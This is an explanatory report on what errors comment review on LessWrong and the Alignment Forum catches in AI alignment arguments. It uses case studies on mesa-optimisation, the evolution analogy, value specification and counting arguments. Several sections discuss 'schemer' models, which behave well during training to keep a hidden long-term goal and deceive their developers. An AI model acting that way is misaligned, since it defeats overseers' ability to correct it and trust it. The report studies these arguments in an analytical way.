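# Which errors in AI alignment arguments forum comments catch, and which only later experiments or proofs reveal

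## How alignment arguments are posted, discussed and corrected

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they train a system on a stand-in, such as the approval of human raters, and the system may learn to score well on the stand-in without doing what the designers wanted. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. Others argue about systems that nobody has built yet, including what goals training would give them, whether they would let people correct them, and how likely a catastrophe is.

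Researchers have published much of the argument about AI alignment as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. In comment review, readers check a post and reply publicly beneath it, doing some of what referees do for a journal. Comment review clearly catches some mistakes, but it is harder to tell whether it catches certain kinds and misses others. The answer affects how far to trust a post that drew forty comments and no serious objection.

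### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009 as an offshoot of a group blog. Its team describes it as a forum for improving human reasoning and decision-making. They say it has so much AI content because the field deals with how minds work, the site began with Yudkowsky's writings, and many members decided years ago that AI would matter enormously for humanity's future.

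The same team built the Alignment Forum. According to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, it opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched on 29 October that year, replacing an Agent Foundations Forum that dated from about 2015. Its developers wrote in the launch notice that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but a forum seemed more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

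Forum review is faster than journal review. A journal editor chooses a few experts and waits for their reports before publishing, whereas a forum post is public at once and any checking comes afterwards. Calling forum review "more comprehensive" is a bolder claim, since no reader has a duty to check anything. Complaints about thin expert attention are common, and a group is now preparing an Alignment Journal. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, uses "peer review", in quotation marks, to explain the phrase "distributed rating of quality". But a reader can rate an argument in a second without checking it, which can take a month.

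By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, an average of about four and a half comments per post. The comments include thanks, jokes and requests for clarification as well as refutations.

### Posting and promotion

Only members can post and comment on the Alignment Forum without review. The forum had 50 to 100 members at launch, and the 2021 FAQ gives the same range. Their posts and comments also appear automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (July 2018) explains that this setup is meant to give members a focused technical discussion that newcomers can still follow and talk about.

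A LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it. The same post can therefore have different comments on each site, and Alignment Forum readers may not see a newcomer's refutation posted on LessWrong. According to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the forum automatically suggests authors to the moderators as candidates for membership if members often promote their work and give it many votes.

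Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts directly to the Alignment Forum. Each submission appears on LessWrong immediately and enters a review queue. The forum promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. If several members are discussing the post on LessWrong, administrators take that as a sign that it fits. They judge submissions on quality and fit, and the rules don't require anyone to check a proof or examine a dataset.

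LessWrong moderators review new users' first contributions and sort posts into personal ones, which can be on any subject, and frontpage ones, which should be of lasting interest and try to explain more than to persuade. Each week they also "curate" about three posts, which go out by email. According to the LessWrong FAQ, the list had more than 30,000 subscribers by January 2025, and over half typically opened the email. The moderators curate posts they find especially well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important, but these posts can still contain mistaken arguments.

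Under a policy LessWrong adopted in March 2026, authors must put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised in a marked block, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. The moderators' reasoning applies directly to comment review, because a reader who asks an author "why are you so confident of this?" needs an answer from someone who actually held the belief.

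### What the votes measure

Karma is the vote score of a post or comment. A user's karma is the sum of the scores on what they have written, and the more they have, the more their votes count. In the table of vote weights by jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer and 2 from a user with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which a user casts by holding the button down, is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma, 13 from one with 100,000 and 16 from one with 500,000. The Alignment Forum keeps a second score from its own voters, which LessWrong displays beside an omega sign.

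Posts with more karma stay near the top of the front page for longer, and their authors gain voting power. An upvote officially means "I want to see more of this", so readers can upvote an argument without checking that it holds. In *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, a site administrator complained that many people upvote only what they agree with, so arguments for conclusions readers already hold start with a strong advantage. In 2022 the site added a separate agree/disagree vote on comments, which does not affect karma. It helps readers see whether voters thought a useful comment was right or wrong, but not whether any of those voters had checked it.

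A reader of LessWrong's FAQ complained that late comments tend to go unseen because the first good ones collect votes and stay on top. Someone replied that they thought the site had already changed the sorting. If the complaint is right, fewer people will see corrections that take a long time to work out, such as a counterexample that takes six weeks to find.

### Five kinds of error

The errors at issue fall into five types. The examples are invented.

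*Conceptual ambiguity* is using a word in one sense to support an argument and in another to draw its conclusion. For example, an author might argue that every trained model is an optimiser, because training selected it for high scores, and that optimisers resist being switched off. In the first claim, "optimiser" means a product of optimisation, but in the second it means something that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

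*Misapplied probability* means calculating a probability with a rule whose conditions are not met. For example, an author might list ten goals that an AI could end up with, observe that nine are harmful and put the risk at 90 per cent. That calculation is valid only if the ten goals are equally likely, and nothing about the list makes them so. A lottery ticket can only win or lose, but that does not give it a 50 per cent chance of winning.

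An *overreaching analogy* applies a conclusion about one system to another that differs in a way that matters to the conclusion. For example, an author recommends training a model on weak attempts at manipulation because a weakened virus protects the body against the full-strength one. The body's immune memory of the weak strain also works against the strong one, but the author gives no reason to expect anything similar in a neural network.

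A *hidden empirical assumption* is an unstated claim about how systems or people behave that an argument depends on and only observation can check. For example, an author might propose catching a deceptive model by reading the reasoning it writes before each answer, without mentioning that this works only if the written reasoning matches whatever produces the answer.

An *undefined term* is a word that has never been given an exact meaning, so nobody can tell which statement the author is claiming or proving. For example, an author might claim that a "corrigible" agent, one that lets people correct it, will build only corrigible successors. One reader might take "corrigible" to mean that the agent obeys a shutdown command, and another that it also never tries to prevent people from giving the command. The claim might be true under one definition and false under the other.

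The hypothesis to test is that commenters often catch the first three types, while hidden assumptions and undefined terms go unnoticed until someone runs an experiment or attempts a proof. We might expect this because both senses of an ambiguous word are on the page, as are the ten goals and the virus, whereas an assumption the author never wrote down is not. A vague word can also seem clear until somebody has to put it into symbols.

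There are also reasons to doubt this pattern. A reader who has trained models may recognise a hidden assumption because they once made it themselves. Asking "What do you mean by corrigible?" takes almost no effort, but hundreds of readers could still miss an ambiguity that the whole community shares. The pattern would fail if commenters had named many hidden assumptions well before experiments tested them, or if well-discussed posts remained ambiguous for years.

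### From objection to correction

A comment shows where an objection was posted, but not necessarily how the error was found. Someone who comments that an argument fails with three agents may have skimmed the post or spent three weeks on the algebra, and the comment can look the same either way. On LessWrong's own FAQ, a commenter reported that a link about voting power led to an outdated file, which said a normal vote could be worth up to three points, though the limit had been two since February 2020. Rereading the FAQ would not have revealed this error, because finding it required comparing the linked file with how the site now worked. Crediting comment review with every error reported in a comment would therefore overstate what reading can catch. Someone who finds a flaw just by reading may also publish it as a new post or a paper without leaving a comment, so excluding all errors published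 elsewhere would understate what reading can catch.

The useful evidence consists of *documented corrections*, cases in which one can read and date the original claim, the objection and any response from the author. These cases can be compared on five points: who flagged the error, how long after the post went up, how they found it (reading, proof, re-running code or experiment), whether anyone demonstrated the error, and whether the author accepted it.

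This report uses three terms narrowly. A person *flags* an error by saying what it is, so a downvote without a comment does not count. A person *demonstrates* an error by showing it through argument, proof or data. The author *accepts* a correction by revising the claim. Different people may flag and demonstrate the same error, years apart, and the author often never accepts the correction.

Maintainers sometimes accept a criticism in the comments but leave the text unchanged, as happened with the Alignment Forum's FAQ, which recommends four introductory series of posts to newcomers. One reader commented that they had taken the list literally in late 2021, started with the series at the top and found it a confusing introduction, and they suggested other courses. Another reader added that the list contained nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. A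 maintainer agreed that an update was due, but the copy on the Forum's own site, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still gives the same four series. Counting such agreement as a correction would overstate how many errors comments fix.

An author's acceptance of an objection does not prove that the original argument was wrong, because a persuasive objection can itself be mistaken. An author may also reject a sound objection.

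### What the record leaves out

Documented corrections cannot show what fraction of errors commenters catch, because errors that nobody noticed go unrecorded. Suppose a search turned up 27 corrected ambiguities and 3 corrected hidden assumptions, all found by commenters. The arguments might have contained 30 errors of each type, with commenters catching 90% of the ambiguities and 10% of the hidden assumptions. Or they might have contained 54 ambiguities and 6 hidden assumptions, with commenters catching half of each. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know how many errors there were to begin with, as they do when they deliberately plant mistakes in a manuscript.

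Some corrections don't appear in the published discussion. Authors show drafts to friends and fix errors before posting. On LessWrong, an author with 50 karma can delete comments on their own personal posts, and an author with 2,000 can also delete them on their own frontpage posts. A public moderation log lists deletions, but few people tracing an old argument would think to check it.

The cases that survive tend to involve famous posts. High karma keeps a post visible, and curation emails it to thousands of people. More readers make it more likely that someone objects and that somebody later writes about the error. An obscure post with the same flaw may have had no careful reader, and its empty comment section looks the same as that of a post that several experts read and found sound.

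The most awkward limit is that people often classify errors in hindsight. Suppose a plan has two models check the same code, and the author multiplies their error rates to get the chance that both miss a bug. This is valid only if the two models' misses are independent. The error looks like misapplied probability if a commenter points this out the next day, but like a hidden empirical assumption if nobody does and an experiment two years later shows both models missing the same bugs. If enough errors were labelled this way, it would be true by construction that comments catch some types of error and experiments reveal others. The safeguard is to classify each error from the wording of the original argument before looking at how it was found, and to leave it unclassified if the wording supports two labels.

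## Ambiguous terms and stretched analogies in comment threads

In August 2020 Adam Scholl posted notes on LessWrong about an interview with Matt Botvinick, director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, and about a 2018 paper from Botvinick's group. The post soon had more votes from Alignment Forum members than any earlier post. Its main conclusion depended on the meaning of "learning algorithm". The comment thread is a good place to look for caught ambiguities because several people explained what they had noticed, when, and whether they had said anything.

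### A learning algorithm inside a network

Botvinick's group trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to an input) to earn more reward. According to Botvinick, a separate learning algorithm then emerged inside the network, though nobody had set out to build one. The researchers expected this to happen whenever reinforcement learning trained a system with memory on a series of similar tasks.

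Scholl read this as a fairly clear case of *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the one its designers intended. He took it as tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards such models, and wrote that it alarmed him.

The argument in the comments was mostly about the group's work on bandit problems, which take their name from slot machines. In outline, the experiment goes like this:

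1. The experimenters give each of two levers a chance of paying out, and don't tell the network what the chances are.
2. The network pulls a lever. Its choice and the reward become part of its input for the next pull, and its memory carries over from one pull to the next.
3. After a run of pulls, called an episode, the levers get new odds. Over many episodes, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the total reward.
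4. The experimenters freeze the weights and give the network levers with odds it has not met before. It tries them out and then settles on the better one.

Once the weights are frozen, the network can improve only through changes in its internal activity, which is what the researchers meant by a second learning algorithm. They found the same result on a task that monkeys had done for juice, in which the better of two pictures kept changing. On another task, the network learned faster when the odds were unstable and slower when they were steady, much as people do.

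Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, commented that this was "extremely basic RL [reinforcement learning] theory". To illustrate with an invented example, suppose one lever pays 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and chance decides in each episode which is which. A network that ignores past results wins half its pulls on average. A network that tries the left lever once, stays with it if it pays and otherwise switches for good wins 82 per cent of its later pulls on average. Training that rewards winning will therefore favour networks that respond to their own recent history. In the theory of decisions under partial information, the general rule is that an agent's best policy depends on what it has observed so far.

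Shah thought it reasonable to describe the network either as responding to past observations or as having acquired a learning algorithm. But he objected to readers letting the result change their minds about whether trained networks tend to contain inner searchers. If the result was almost certain either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the result should barely change anyone's estimate.

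The argument uses "learning algorithm" ambiguously. In a weak sense, a network has a learning algorithm if it does better as it gathers observations, and the experiment establishes that. Scholl's alarm is justified only in a stronger sense, in which something inside the network pursues a goal by searching over possible actions. One commenter pointed out that a very crude rule could also do better with more observations: nine times in ten, choose the picture that gave the best rewards over the last ten steps, and otherwise choose at random. Another replied that researchers in this area think the networks do something cleverer, keeping running statistics that approximate the best possible strategy for a gambler who doesn't know the odds. That may well be right, but a network can estimate odds accurately without searching over possible actions.

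Scholl said he was confused about how people used the word "search", and joked that he had started to see search in everything. Shah answered that if the word covers that much, any generally intelligent system is a mesa-optimiser by definition, so no experiment can make the claim more or less likely.

By the time Shah wrote his objection, the post had 58 Alignment Forum karma, the most of any post there, although someone noted that voters' weights grow over time and that its lead over a few other posts meant little. LessWrong's moderators had curated it, and it had influenced at least one other post. Shah saw this as the community's failure, not Scholl's, and said he was sorry to see people downvoting the post afterwards.

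Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term mesa-optimisation, had spotted the problem before Shah commented. He had told another researcher, Adam Shimi, that the post contained nothing new and gave no evidence about the internal structure of models. He upvoted it but left no comment. He explained that he wanted to encourage posts that engage with academic papers and felt he would only be repeating things he had already published. The moderator who curated the post had relied mainly on two colleagues' judgement, partly because there seemed to be little disagreement, an impression to which Hubinger's silence contributed.

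Before arguing with Shah, Scholl said that he did not work in machine learning, summarised Shah's position as four claims and asked Shah to correct the summary. His best point was that the result had surprised the researchers, which would be odd if it were basic theory. Most were neuroscientists by training, but a few had computer science degrees and all but one had co-authored earlier machine-learning papers. Researchers at OpenAI had also described a similar network as learning within its own activations.

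Shah admitted that he couldn't explain the surprise and that it counted against his claim that any specialist would find the result obvious. He added that the OpenAI researchers had not called their result surprising and that the DeepMind group was writing for neuroscientists. The concession matters less than it may seem, because the researchers' surprise shows what they expected, while anyone can work through the two levers on paper and see that a successful network has to use its history.

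Scholl kept his interpretation but added a note to the post saying that Shah and Hubinger disagreed. A reader who had called the result a big deal edited their comment to say they were less sure. The curator edited the curation notice to say that they no longer particularly endorse it in light of Shah's comment, but that they haven't really vetted his comment either, so both the error and the correction spread partly on trust.

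### Human evolution as a forecast for AI

On 11 April 2023, Pope criticised a common analogy between human evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while the techniques that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this often point out that natural selection took millions of years to shape the human brain, and that humans then went from stone tools to spacecraft in almost no evolutionary time. They compare natural selection to the training procedure and the brain to something inside a trained model, which would start gaining abilities far faster than training could add them.

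Pope replied that the human jump came from culture. What other animals learn is lost when they die, and only their genes reach the next generation, but human children also inherit some of what earlier generations learned. Pope estimated that a brain making two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the balance of genes. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

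That figure depends on treating one update in one brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thought the brain's updates were probably better, which would widen the gap, but he had no measurement. The exact number doesn't matter to the argument, since even a gap a hundred times smaller would be enormous.

Pope says AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. To recreate the human situation, they would have to run a learner inside their training process for billions of steps, adjust the outer process once, delete the learner with everything it knew, and start again. Researchers have tried much milder versions. One, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computing power in an inner loop, and a later group got about the same performance after removing almost all of that loop.

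Pope illustrated the point with EVO-Inc., an imaginary car company whose cars sometimes explode. An investigation finds that insane space clowns run the company and use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers may have their own fire problems, but they can learn almost nothing about those problems from EVO-Inc.

He stated the argument as an explicit conditional: if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI development, then we shouldn't mention evolution when forecasting how fast AI will progress, even as an illustration. Together, the best replies attacked every part of this argument.

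Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, challenged the inference in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), written after Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Mowshowitz argued that people constantly learn from past cases whose mechanisms they understand and that don't match the new case exactly, and that Pope's standard would rule out most such comparisons. He also thought we could learn something about manufacturers from discovering landmines on a dominant manufacturer's cars. Pope answered in the comments that evolution is not a human organisation and doesn't fail for the reasons organisations do. Pope's clown example was meant to show that two situations can look alike and have entirely different causes.

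One commenter doubted on biological grounds that we understand the mechanism, and called Pope's account of evolutionary history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass on useful information without genes. Parents teach their young, offspring receive microbes and hormonal signals from their mothers, and beavers inherit dams. With so many ways around the genetic bottleneck, it would be odd if no animal before humans had exploited so large a gain.

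Other replies argued that AI development does have the mechanism. They compared an AI that helps with AI research to a person working out how to teach other people, and an AI that looks for new training data to a parent preparing lessons for a child. Pope had already named both as possible routes to a fast takeoff, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities. He expected a smaller jump than humanity's, because neither route would suddenly release a process thousands of times faster than everything before it. He also expected that developers could study both routes by experimenting on existing systems.

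In one exchange, a commenter asked whether a better algorithm might let a single training run produce importantly new abilities. The reply was that no developer would suddenly get between 100,000 and a billion times more computing power than its predecessors. The commenter reasonably called this a strawman, since a better algorithm needn't use any extra computing power.

Pope's argument is strong against anyone who infers the size of a future AI jump from the size of the human one. It is weaker as a case against mentioning evolution at all, because that case requires his explanation of the human jump to be right and complete, which is a question for biologists. A reader who knew some biology noticed that his criticism of the overreaching analogy relied on this empirical assumption.

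The thread also revealed an ambiguity in "sharp left turn". When a reader summarised the essay, Pope suggested calling the acceleration "fast takeoff", because "sharp left turn" also implies that a system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. The 100,000-fold figure is relevant only to the acceleration. Pope argued separately against citing modern humans, who pursue many things that don't spread their genes, as a case of a trained system going wrong in a new environment. Because the brain learns throughout life, he argued, ancient and modern humans are more like separate training runs on different data than one system in two environments.

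Pope made his case in his own post, after criticising related analogies in two earlier ones. Winning the prize didn't end the argument about evolution, which resumed after the philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms agreed with MacAskill that the analogy is informative in some ways but of limited value. The most basic difference he named was that evolution wasn't trying to do anything, which is unrelated to culture.

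### Understanding human values or caring about them

Much of the early writing on AI alignment used stories about wishes. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a machine that brings about whatever outcome you specify. You ask it to move your elderly mother far from the centre of a burning building, and it throws her out of the building. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, but you didn't say so, and listing everything you wanted would take a very long time.

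By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 answered everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Some critics said this showed that the wish stories had been wrong. MIRI's researchers replied that nobody had doubted an advanced AI would understand what people want, and that the difficulty was getting it to care.

In October 2023, Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this reply overlooked the difference between understanding human values and specifying them. An AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. Specifying them means having a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is, in a form that people can consult and build into other systems. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to providing this at the level of an ordinary person, since people could ask it. He did not claim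 that GPT-4 cared about human values. He argued that MIRI's researchers had once described both specifying values and making an AI care about them as hard, so they should now think alignment somewhat easier than they had.

Barnett supported this with old texts. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In a technical agenda from the same year, MIRI's researchers wrote that a system clever enough to work out its intended goals must also be deliberately built to pursue them, which fits their later account. They also wrote that spelling out people's full intentions for a machine was implausible even for simple tasks, which fits Barnett's account.

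Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered in the comments on Barnett's post. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans would approve of. He said the wish stories were about how much detail has to go into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He compared GPT-4's good predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, a real improvement to a part that was never the main obstacle. Barnett replied that he had not attributed the view that prediction would be hard to Yudkowsky, and had said so in the post. He said Yudkowsky seemed to be answering "a stock character" made up of everyone who had used similar arguments before.

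Soares also thought Barnett had misunderstood him. He quoted the abstract of his own paper on value learning, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. After Barnett explained the distinction again, Soares wrote that he could still only half-see it.

Barnett had used the phrase "value identification problem" for the task of specifying values. Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one and traced the phrase to a three-sentence stub on Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky published explanations of alignment ideas. The stub describes the problem as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent, and Bensinger wasn't sure whether that meant in the agent's beliefs or in its goals. That uncertainty is probably the best evidence in the thread that the early vocabulary was ambiguous, because Bensinger had worked with Yudkowsky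 and Soares for ten years and was arguing against Barnett.

After Barnett clarified what he meant by a specification, Bensinger accepted that it differed from mere understanding but said that MIRI had never considered it an important part of alignment. Barnett then cited another Arbital passage, according to which a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value" would probably solve the whole problem. The passage supports Barnett unless the function has to be far better than an ordinary person's judgement, which the passage leaves unclear.

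"Human values" had two meanings in the thread as well. One commenter noticed that Barnett seemed to mean what people say they value when asked. MIRI's researchers often meant what people would want after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and better arguments. GPT-4 can report the ordinary answers, but finding the idealised ones might take years of new moral thinking. Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky's full ambition required the ideal version. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky had also recommended building more limited AI systems first, and had expected it to be hard to tell even those systems what counted as doing a task safely.

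Nobody conceded the historical point. A year later, Barnett stood by the content of his post but said he had been "too careless with my language", and the post now opens with a warning against a particular misreading. In a review, Seth Herd called the post extremely important but badly executed, and said the discussion had essentially failed to make progress. By October 2024, Yudkowsky had added a note to his 2007 essay about how to read it, and Barnett was arguing with him about the note. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu were still complaining that the AI safety community had no standard argument or single text that critics could respond to.

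An ambiguity that readers left in place from 2007 until 2023 would be a serious counterexample to the idea that comment review is good at catching ambiguities. There is some evidence that this happened. Shah recalled that when he joined the field in late 2017, he saw the problem as constructing a utility function for an AI to optimise, which is much closer to specifying values than to making an AI care. He later decided that this view was wrong. Bensinger had even written an essay to clear up the confusion, about a genie that "knows but doesn't care". Barnett read it as a warning about an AI that follows its written objective too exactly, while the MIRI side used it as a warning about an AI with the wrong motives.

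People already knew the difference between understanding and caring, which MIRI's researchers had stated repeatedly. Commenters had also questioned whether work on everyday instructions addressed the main problem. In an earlier thread about stopping household robots from breaking vases, Abram Demski warned that methods that worked for such robots might fail for very intelligent systems, and that a large literature on them could make things worse. It remained unclear whether a usable specification of ordinary human values belonged to the hard part of alignment. Before language models, that question had few consequences, because nobody had a machine that could describe human values well, and many people assumed that one would arrive only shortly before superintelligence. Yudkowsky said that nobody at MIRI had expected GPT-4, so they hadn't phrased their explanations to prevent this misreading.

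This is a partial counterexample. Closer reading in 2007 could have separated the meanings, but it took a working system to make people do it. Like a hidden empirical assumption, an ambiguity can go unnoticed until events force people to choose between its meanings.

### What the readers who noticed had in common

The bandit experiment shows that readers can miss an ambiguity even when a post gives both senses of the word. Scholl's post described the setup accurately, but readers who didn't know reinforcement learning theory had no reason to think the result was unremarkable. Shah was 98 per cent confident that most of the people who upvoted the post had missed the point. Another commenter thought many hadn't read it carefully, because a post with high karma looks as though someone has already checked it. Under either explanation, catching the ambiguity required a reader who already knew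 what the experiment should produce.

The evolution dispute was similar, except that no single person knew enough. Pope saw that the analogy left out how developers allocate computing power, and the commenter who raised the biological objection saw that Pope's explanation didn't account for beavers.

Expertise helped less under Barnett's post. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger knew the old arguments better than anyone, but they had spent years correcting people who thought MIRI expected AI to be bad at understanding language, and Barnett's claim looked much like that misreading. Mowshowitz, another practised reader, posted a draft summary in the comments, and another commenter told him he had missed the distinction. The most useful contributions came from bystanders who restated both positions in a few lines and asked whether they had them right. Barnett accepted one such summary as reasonably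 accurate. Another reader, whose own summary Barnett largely endorsed, said that the post alone hadn't been enough, and that they had understood the argument only after a different commenter set out what each side was claiming.

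## Arguments that count possible AI goals to estimate risk

Some alignment researchers estimate the risk from AI by counting the goals an AI could have. They reason that if far more of these goals would lead it to deceive its developers than to serve them, training will probably produce one of the deceptive goals. Critics say this misapplies probability. The best-known dispute over such *counting arguments* began in February 2024 and was still going on in May 2026.

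### Two arguments for expecting schemers

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined counting arguments in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He calls a model a *schemer* if it behaves well in training because it has a longer-term goal and expects good behaviour to help it pursue that goal later. Suppose a model's goal is to control as much computing power as possible in ten years. It might answer every coding question correctly now so that its developers release it without changing its goal.

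One argument for expecting schemers runs as follows:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will play along in training whatever the goal is.
3. So more of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

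Carlsmith called this the strict counting argument. He didn't rest his case on it, because training might favour one kind of model over the other. He gave more weight to a hazy version. Because there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, he thought we should take the possibility seriously unless we have further reason to think training avoids them. He admitted that this was "not especially principled". He also thought that some form of counting lay behind most other arguments for expecting schemers, so a flaw in it would affect those arguments too.

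### Equal chances and the cube factory

The strict argument is that a schemer is more likely because there are more schemers among the possible models. This is valid if all the possible models are equally likely. Assuming this without evidence relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The principle works for dice only because manufacturers make dice that land on each face equally often.

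In other cases, the principle of indifference can give contradictory answers. In a puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of any length up to 2 cm, and we want the chance that the next cube has sides of 1 cm or less.

- If all lengths up to 2 cm are equally likely, the chance is 1/2.
- Each face has an area of up to 4 square centimetres, and a 1 cm cube has faces of 1 square centimetre. If all areas are equally likely, the chance is 1/4.
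- The volume can be up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a 1 cm cube has a volume of 1. If all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

All three answers are about the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing about the factory has no reason to prefer length to area or volume.

Goals are harder still to count, because they don't come in natural units. Someone who lists hoarding coins, stamps and electricity as three separate goals, and helpfulness as one, counts three bad goals for every good one. If they split helpfulness into thirty kinds of help, they count ten good goals for every bad one, even though the AI hasn't changed.

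### A parody about memorising

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 27 February 2024) uses the same reasoning to reach a plainly false conclusion, that training should usually produce a neural network that overfits because there are more ways to overfit than to generalise. A network generalises if it learns a pattern that also works on new examples, and overfits if it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. To generalise, it has to follow a fairly specific rule, but to overfit it can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen.

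Their example was adding two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that give each problem an answer, right or wrong, has about 430 million digits. Requiring correct answers to 992 training problems removes only about 4,300 of those digits. A function picked at random from those that remain would, on average, get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. But real networks trained on 992 problems do learn to add pairs of numbers that weren't in their training.

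The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more bad functions. In practice they usually generalise better. Supposing that networks can't represent the bad functions doesn't save the argument, because researchers have trained networks that do. Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to get almost everything right on the training set but do no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training arrives at a good network even though many bad ones are nearby.

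This shows that the strict argument's form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so the argument can't establish that schemers are likely without some extra fact about training. Belrose and Pope went further, rejecting the principle of indifference altogether and applying the same objection to Carlsmith's hazy argument. They put the chance that scheming would emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

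Their refutation also depended on years of experiments by other people. Before deep learning became popular, researchers commonly assumed that a model with more adjustable numbers than data points would overfit. A popular 2006 textbook illustrated this with curves that passed through every data point but were far off in between. Careful readers had access to that reasoning for years, but the success of very large networks was mostly what changed people's minds. Misapplied probability can be hard to catch by reading, even when the calculation is written out.

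A commenter objected that the counterexample was hand-picked. People use today's training methods because those methods generalise, the commenter argued, so a counting argument would fail there. Belrose replied that developers will probably train future systems with some variant of the same method. That is a fair reply, but developers select methods by how well the resulting models do on tests, and a capable schemer would do well on tests too, so rejecting networks that overfit won't necessarily exclude schemers.

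### Functions and programs

Evan Hubinger, who had used a counting argument in an earlier talk on deceptive AI, wrote that he did not recognise his view in the post. He agreed that networks generalise, but thought the parody should have counted programs rather than functions.

A function is a complete list of which output goes with which input. Many programs can compute the same function, and simple functions have more such programs, because a short program leaves room for text that does nothing, such as code comments.

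Hubinger made the point with symbols and infinitely long programs, but it is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose every program is a string of 10 bits, each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, so all 1,024 strings are equally likely. The training data are points on a straight line.

- A program that draws the line needs 3 particular bits at the start. The other 7 do nothing and can have any values, so 128 strings draw the line.
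- A program that memorises the points needs 4 particular bits at the start. It uses the next 4 to settle what it does everywhere else, which can happen in 16 ways, and the last 2 do nothing. There are 16 memorising functions with 4 strings each, or 64 strings in all.

Functions that memorise the data outnumber the line by 16 to 1, but when programs are counted instead, those that compute the line outnumber those that memorise by 128 to 64. Hubinger concluded that a counting argument done properly predicts generalisation, so the parody does not discredit counting.

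He then argued that the same method can favour scheming. Suppose an aligned goal takes 6 bits to write down. The other 4 bits are free, so 16 strings have that goal. A schemer needs 4 bits to specify that it has some long-term goal and 5 more to specify which one. Each of the 32 possible scheming goals has only 2 strings, but together they have 64, four times as many as the aligned goal, even though the aligned goal is simpler than any particular scheming goal.

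If having some long-term goal took 7 bits instead of 4, only 8 strings would produce a schemer, compared with 16 for the aligned goal. The result depends on which description is shorter, and nobody has measured either length in a real network. Hubinger said that readers could dispute this assumption, and he claimed only that the argument was sound if one granted it.

Another commenter noticed a second assumption, that only one goal earns high reward without scheming. A model might pursue any of several goals that closely track reward during training, none of them long-term. With four such goals of 6 bits each, the count in the example becomes 64 to 64. Hubinger, who made the argument, replied that this was exactly right and that more realistic assumptions quickly make the mathematics harder.

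Belrose mainly objected that training adjusts the weights of a neural network whose size and structure stay fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger's weighting comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that gives a program half as much weight for each extra bit. No real computer can carry it out. Belrose also said this weighting wasn't indifferent, since it strongly favours short programs. Hubinger answered that the preference follows from treating every bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both were right because equal chances for bits produce very unequal chances for functions, much as in the cube factory example.

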